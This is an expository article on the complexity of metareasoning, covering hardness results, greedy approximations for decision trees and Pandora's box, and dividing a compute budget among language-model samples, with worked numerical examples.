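Let *h* be a history of tests and answers. For each state, multiply its prior probability by the probability of those answers if it is the true state, and call the result its weight. When no tests remain, the value *V*₀(*h*) is the weight of *θ* times *u(θ)* if *θ* is the only state still possible, and 0 otherwise. When *k* tests remain, the agent picks the test with the highest total value over its possible answers:

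*Vₖ(h)* = max over tests *q* of Σ over answers *a* of *Vₖ₋₁(h, q, a)*.

The best expected utility is the value of the empty history with *N* tests remaining. A computer can find it by following one history at a time. At each of the *N* levels it stores the current test and answer, a running total and the best total so far, and reuses this storage for the next history. The numbers have polynomially many digits, so the calculation fits in polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time. Together with Theorem 4, this makes the problem PSPACE-complete for such budgets.

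### What greedy testing guarantees

The proof of Theorem 3 implies that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best policy's value. In the instances built from SET-COVER, the best expected utility is either 0 or the prior probability of *b*. An algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of the best value would therefore find a policy that identifies *b* whenever one exists, which would solve SET-COVER.

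The problem becomes possible to approximate if the agent has no fixed budget, keeps testing until it knows the state, and tries to keep the expected amount of testing low. Computer scientists call this version the optimal decision tree problem and have studied it for more than fifty years, with applications such as medical diagnosis and species identification. It is also NP-hard, but simple greedy rules have an approximation guarantee.

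In *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025) analysed a rule that always picks the test with the highest expected number of newly eliminated states per unit of cost. With eight equally likely states, a test that splits them four and four always eliminates four. A test that splits them seven and one eliminates 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 7 = 1.75 on average. The rule picks the even split if the tests cost the same, but the uneven one if the even split costs three times as much.

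For *m* states, the expected cost of this rule is at most 8(1 + ln *m*) times the lowest possible, whatever the costs and prior probabilities. With 1,000 states, the factor is about 63. Guaranteeing a factor smaller than ln *m*, or about 6.9 for 1,000 states, is NP-hard. When all states are equally likely, *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) improves the greedy guarantee to 4(1 + ln(*m* − 1)), or about 32 for 1,000 states.

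The logarithm reflects the number of rounds of elimination. Szyfelbein (2026), in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, shows this with an algorithm that chooses tests in groups. Each round selects a low-cost group of tests that shrinks the set of possible states by a constant factor, whatever the answers. Any policy that identifies the state must at some point narrow the set to half its size, so each round costs at most a constant times the best worst-case cost. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the number of states. The algorithm's worst-case cost is at most 3.65 log₂ *m* times the best possible, and its average cost is at most 7.3 log₂ *m* times the best possible.

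*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives a more general account of when greedy choices work. An objective is adaptive submodular if the expected gain from a test never increases as the agent observes more results. If running another test also never lowers the objective in expectation, a greedy policy with a fixed number of tests achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible expected value.

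The utility in STATE-DISAMBIGUATION is not adaptively submodular. At the start of the gap example, the detour test has an expected gain of 0 because it cannot identify the gap on its own. After a silent drop test, the gap is a hole with probability 1/3. If it is a hole, the detour test would prove it half the time, so the test's expected gain rises to 1/6. Golovin and Krause show that, under standard complexity assumptions, approximation can be almost impossible for objectives without this property.

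If the state determines the answer to every test, the total prior probability of the states that the tests rule out is adaptive submodular, so the 63% guarantee applies to it. But an agent can rule out most of the probability and still not be certain of the state. For an agent that keeps testing until it is certain, Golovin and Krause bound the expected number of tests by (ln(1/*p*) + 1)² times the best possible, where *p* is the prior probability of the least likely state.

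All these guarantees for identifying a state assume that the state determines every answer, as in Theorem 3. If answers are random but repeating a test gives an independent result, the agent can average out the noise. It can't do this under persistent noise, where a repeated test always gives the same answer, as it would for the robot checking whether it is indoors. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) gave the first approximation guarantees for noisy tests. Its logarithmic bound relied on a claim about adaptive submodularity that later turned out to be flawed, according to Jia, Navidi and colleagues in *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (2023). Other researchers have since proved a slightly weaker bound.

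Jia and colleagues study persistent noise in a model where, as in Definition 5, some tests return random answers in some states. Let *c* be the largest number of tests with random answers in any one state, and *r* the largest number of states in which any one test has random answers. Their algorithm's expected cost is within a factor of order min(*c*, *r*) + log *m* of the best possible. This guarantee weakens as more answers become random. When almost all answers are random, however, they recover a logarithmic factor if the agent accepts a small chance of error.

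These results require that for every pair of states, some test gives one fixed answer in the first state and a different fixed answer in the second. The gap example fails this condition because, although the drop test separates a staircase from a canyon, no test is certain to separate a hole from either of them. The instances in the proof of Theorem 4 also fail it, because *b* gives random answers to every test that could separate it from a clause. For such cases, Jia and colleagues let the agent stop once it has narrowed the possibilities to a group of states in which no test is certain to separate any two.

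When the condition holds, greedy testing can do far better than its guarantee. Jia and colleagues took a database of chemicals and yes-or-no tests, removed chemicals until the tests could distinguish every remaining pair, and tried their algorithms on the result. Their best algorithm needed 8.36 tests on average when the 255 remaining chemicals were equally likely, compared with a theoretical minimum of 7.99.

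## What an agent can do when the best allocation is out of reach

Conitzer and Sandholm take their results to show that an agent cannot always compute the policies that decision theory recommends, and they write that the results "are not intended as an argument against metareasoning". The theorems concern exact optima in the worst case, so they don't rule out methods that come close to the optimum or methods that are exact on the instances an agent usually meets. Conitzer and Sandholm suggested looking for fast methods in special cases, for approximations that are always fast, and for results on settings where deliberation reduces the agent's utility instead of having a fixed limit. Results of all three kinds exist, and some are older than the 2003 paper.

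### Dividing time when returns diminish

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on tasks whose early steps gain nothing. If each step on a task instead gains no more than the step before it, an agent can divide its budget optimally with a greedy rule that gives each step to the task with the largest next gain. No division of *N* steps can yield more than the sum of the *N* largest step gains across all tasks, and the greedy rule obtains exactly that sum because the larger gains come first within each task.

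Repeated sampling from a language model fits this pattern. The model answers the same question several times, and a checker, such as a set of tests for code, picks out a correct answer if there is one. If each sample is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *k* samples is correct with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. One more sample adds *p*(1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, the probability that the first *k* fail and the next one succeeds.

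| Sample | Gain if *p* = 0.5 | Gain if *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2nd | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 3rd | 0.125 | 0.081 |
| 4th | 0.0625 | 0.0729 |

If an agent has five samples to divide between two such questions, the five largest gains are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.1 and 0.09, so the easier question gets three samples and the harder one gets two. The expected number of solved questions is then 0.875 + 0.19 = 1.065. A sixth sample should go to the harder question.

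Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, applied this rule with estimated gains. They trained a small predictor to estimate from the question alone how much further samples would help. On mathematics problems, with an average of eight or more samples per problem, their method matched the success rate of equal allocation with 25–50% less computation. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, beat equal allocation with a predictor that needs less computation than generating a single token. They also beat it by asking the model how likely it was to succeed.

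Wrong estimates can waste samples, however. In the programming experiments of Damani and colleagues, the model had no chance of solving half of the problems, and at high budgets the greedy rule did worse than equal allocation. This happens because the gain estimated by the formula starts low but hardly falls when *p* is small. If the predictor gives an impossible problem a 1% chance per sample, the rule would draw 94 samples for that problem before drawing an eighth for a problem with *p* = 0.5. Damani and colleagues avoided this by grouping problems with similar predictions and setting one budget per group, so that impossible problems shared a budget with ones that were only unlikely to be solved.

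### Dividing time when returns do not diminish

Real performance profiles often break the assumption of diminishing returns. Conitzer and Sandholm point to setup phases and to algorithms that change methods midway. For example, a route planner may improve a tour by exchanging two links at a time until no such exchange helps, then make progress again by exchanging three at a time.

Language models provide another example when there is no checker and the majority answer wins. A second sample alone doesn't improve accuracy, because if it agrees with the first, nothing changes, and if it disagrees, the vote is tied. With *p* = 0.6 and only one possible wrong answer, one or two samples give the right answer 60% of the time, and three give it 64.8%. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3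 scored 51.8% on competition mathematics questions with one sample per question and 51.7% with two. A rule that considers only the gain from the next sample would stop after the first.

Dynamic programming handles profiles of any shape. It solves the problem for one task, then two, then three, and stores the results. Let *B(i, n)* be the highest total quality that the first *i* tasks can reach with *n* steps. Then

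*B(i, n)* = max over *k* from 0 to *n* of *B(i* − 1, *n* − *k)* + *fᵢ(k)*,

where *k* is the number of steps that task *i* receives. In the earlier example built from KNAPSACK, the first task can earn 3 units in 5 steps and the second can earn 4 units in 7. With 12 steps for the two tasks, the program tries every split and finds *B*(2, 12) = *B*(1, 5) + *f*₂(7) = 3 + 4 = 7.

The calculation covers *m* tasks, with about *N* values of *n* for each task and up to *N* values of *k* for each *n*, so it takes about *mN*² operations. For 20 tasks and 1,000 steps, that is 20 million operations, which a computer can do in well under a second.

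This does not contradict Theorem 1, because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. A budget of 10³⁰ steps takes only 31 digits to write down, but dynamic programming would need about 10⁶⁰ operations per task. Computer scientists call a problem weakly NP-hard if it is hard only on instances with very large numbers, and Conitzer and Sandholm note that their proof establishes only this weak form for PERFORMANCE-PROFILES. An agent that counts its budget in seconds, or in blocks of a thousand tokens, can usually find the exact optimum. Coarser units do not help with STATE-DISAMBIGUATION, because SET-COVER is hard even without large numbers.

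A third method is to set a penalty for each unit of computation. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists it alongside dynamic programming and greedy allocation for a service that divides computing power among many queries. For each query, the service picks the amount of computation that maximises expected accuracy minus the total penalty for that query. It then raises or lowers the penalty per unit until the computation for all queries fits the budget. This method is attractive because the service can treat each query separately once the penalty per unit is set.

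Zhai and colleagues used a penalty on samples to find a good number of them for each training question, then trained a classifier to predict that number for new questions. With an average budget of three samples per question, DeepSeek-V3 scored 57.5% on the competition questions, compared with 53.4% when the number of samples for each question was random. The penalty method scored 58.6% when it had full knowledge of how accuracy depended on the number of samples.

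Pricing does not solve the allocation problem exactly for every profile, although Zhai and colleagues state without qualification that it is exact. Suppose the agent in the KNAPSACK example has 11 steps. At a price just under 0.6 per step, only the first task is worth running, and it uses 5 steps. Once the price falls below 4/7, the second task is also worth running in full, and the two tasks together use 12 steps. No price leads to a total between 5 and 12, so an agent using pricing can spend only 5 steps and gets 3 units of quality. Dividing all 11 steps between the two tasks would give it 6 units.

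### When the agent has to guess the profiles

All these methods need the profiles, or estimates of them, as input. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the only difficulty is making those estimates. A language model sees three mathematics problems at once and must answer them in order, with one token limit for all three. If it knew how many tokens each problem needed and whether it would succeed, it could find the best plan by comparing the eight possible sets of problems to attempt. Theorem 1 shows that dividing a budget among many tasks is hard even when the agent has this knowledge.

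Zhao and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to either estimate how many tokens a problem would need before solving it or skip the problem. They then used reinforcement learning on whole exam papers, rewarding a correct answer only if the token estimate was also correct. On papers that placed the harder problems early, with a limit of 512 tokens, the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. DeepSeek-V3.2, a 685-billion-parameter model without this training, scored 0.49.

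Fine-tuning on correct solutions without cost predictions produced much of the improvement, raising the score to 0.76. The predictions helped most when the token limit was tight. With a looser limit of 1,024 tokens, training without them scored slightly higher than the full method, at 1.19 against 1.12.

Without special training, language models seem to do little of this planning. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions with stated point values and one token budget for the whole exam. The models could answer in any order and skip questions, but they mostly worked in the order given and used fewer tokens on later questions. The point values had almost no effect on the order or the token use. The five smaller models made a substantial attempt at 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the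 longest. When told to plan their budget, the models spread their effort more evenly but still did not favour the more valuable questions.

### Examining options at a price

ACTION-EVALUATION gives the agent a fixed budget for examining options. In Pandora's box, a closely related problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979, the agent instead pays for each option it examines. The agent faces several closed boxes. Opening a box costs *c* and reveals its value *v*, which is independent of the values in the other boxes. The agent may take only one box, and only after opening it. Weitzman had in mind a firm that must pay for research on a technology before it can adopt it.

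As *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* recounts, the best policy gives each box an index *τ*, which solves

E[max(*v* − *τ*, 0)] = *c*.

The agent opens boxes in descending order of index and stops when the best value it has found is at least as high as every remaining index. A box's index is the fallback value at which the expected gain from opening the box equals the cost of opening it. Suppose a box costs 1 to open and contains 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Its index is 5, because 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 1. An agent that already has something worth more than 5 should leave the box closed.

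Suppose a second box costs 0.5 to open and always contains 4, so its index is 3.5. The agent should open the first box first, even though the second has a higher net value on its own (3.5 against 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1). If it finds 10 it can stop, and otherwise it opens the second, for an expected payoff of −1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3.8. If it started with the second box, it would still want to open the first, whose index of 5 is higher than the 4 it had already found. It would then always open both, and its expected payoff would be 3.7.

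Each index depends on one box alone, so an agent can compute them all quickly. The coins example showed that no such score works under a fixed budget. The boxes differ because paying to open one does not reduce how many others the agent can open.

The problem is no longer simple if the agent may also take a box without opening it, as a student may choose a university without visiting. In the example, the agent should open the first box and, if it is empty, take the second unopened, which saves 0.5 and raises the expected payoff to 4.2. This version is NP-hard in general, but *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* gives an algorithm that achieves at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of the best expected payoff for any *ε* > 0. Beyhaghi and Cai independently found another. Both run in polynomial time for any fixed *ε*, although the time can grow steeply as *ε* shrinks.

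Simpler methods also have guarantees. An agent can follow Weitzman's rule or take the box with the highest average value without opening it, and the better of these two policies always achieves at least half the optimum. In the example they yield 3.8 and 4, so the better one achieves 95% of the optimum, 4.2. Beyhaghi and Cai prove that the best of a slightly larger set of policies achieves at least 80% of the optimum. Each policy in that set decides in advance which box, if any, the agent may take unopened.

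### Examining options under a cap

Fixed budgets are harder to handle, but they also allow approximation guarantees. In October 2026, Guha gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where every examination uses one unit of the budget. It achieves at least (1 − e⁻²)/2, or about 43%, of the best expected payoff. The previous guarantee, by Guha and Munagala, was one third. The exact complexity of this case is still open.

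The algorithm begins with an easier problem in which the agent makes a separate plan for each option. Each plan has a load, which is the probability that the plan ends with the agent taking the option plus the expected share of the budget that the plan uses. The loads must add up to at most 2. Every real policy meets this condition because it takes at most one option and uses at most the whole budget. The best value in the easier problem is therefore an upper bound on what any policy can achieve. The agent then carries out the plans in decreasing order of expected payoff per unit of load, and stops when a plan ends with taking an option. If the budget runs out in the middle of a plan, the agent takes the option it is examining.

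The 43% is measured against this upper bound, so the algorithm can be much closer to the true optimum. Guha constructs a family of instances where the algorithm achieves only about 43% of the bound, yet no policy can do much better. For options that give repeated independent observations between 0 and 1, a second algorithm approaches 63% of the optimum when the budget is large enough relative to the number of options and the achievable payoff.

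Both guarantees require nonnegative payoffs. The options in the proof of Theorem 2 don't meet this requirement, because a bad one is worth −1, and their tests also differ in cost. Adding 1 to every payoff would remove the negative values but make the guarantee useless. In the worked example, the best policy would then earn only about 1.004. The agent would be guaranteed 43% of that, or about 0.43, but it could get 1 without running any tests.

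### Deciding whether to keep thinking

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* appears to reach a much more favourable complexity result. It models the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the cost of each action. The agent has a solver that gradually improves its plan. At every moment, the agent can either act on the current plan or wait while the solver runs for one more step, during which the world may change. For example, a Mars rover faces this choice when a sandstorm is approaching.

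Deciding when to wait is a Markov decision process with one state for each combination of a state of the world and a stage of the solver's calculation. One can build it by running the solver to the end and recording every stage. Standard methods then solve it in time polynomial in its size, so optimal metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than running the solver.

This result is compatible with the PSPACE-hardness of STATE-DISAMBIGUATION because the two results measure difficulty relative to different inputs. A Markov decision process lists every state explicitly. An instance of STATE-DISAMBIGUATION lists only the possible states of the world and the tests, while the agent's situation depends on all the test results so far. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the number of tests, so a method that is polynomial in the length of a list of histories can be exponential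 in the length of the original input. The agent in the Markov decision process also decides only whether to keep thinking, not which computation to run.

Even so, Lin and his co-authors call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". Combining a planning problem of 1,000 states with a solver that takes a million steps would produce a problem with a billion states. Their construction also runs the solver to the end, and by then the agent has the finished plan and no longer needs to decide how long to plan. An agent that has not run the solver would have to learn from experience how the calculation will unfold.

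Metareasoning takes more computation than the planning it controls, so it also starts the regress described earlier, in which every layer of control needs another. As a remedy, Lin and his co-authors propose looking only one step ahead. The agent assumes that it will think for at most one more step and then follow the resulting plan for good. It estimates how much that step would improve the plan, using upper and lower bounds on the plan's cost that the solver already maintains, and takes the step if the improvement exceeds the cost of waiting. It repeats the estimate at every step, so it can go on thinking for longer than it assumed. In experiments on several artificial planning problems, this worked especially well where good control of thinking could help most.

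One-step lookahead stops the regress because its top level takes so little computation that it needs no control of its own. It fails in cases like the earlier example with two conditions, where an agent looking one check ahead would take the safe option at once and miss the net gain of 7 from planning for both.

Philosophers also discuss this regress as a problem about rationality. Suppose a choice is rational only if the deliberation behind it is rational, and that deliberation is rational only if the agent chose it rationally. It is then unclear where justification could start. One reply is that the agent may stop at some level and accept a choice that is good enough. Thorstad (2022) objects in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* that deciding what counts as good enough can take deliberation too, so the regress continues.

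Thorstad proposes to judge each level separately. An action is rational if it is the best available action, and a way of deliberating is rational if it is the best available way, taking into account the time and effort it takes. An agent can therefore deliberate rationally and still end up with a poor action. Agents face only the levels at which they have options, which for humans may be the first few, and at a very high level the best option may be not to deliberate. Agents therefore don't have to solve an infinite series of problems together, but no single level becomes easier, because Thorstad still requires the best option at each one, and Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best option is hard.
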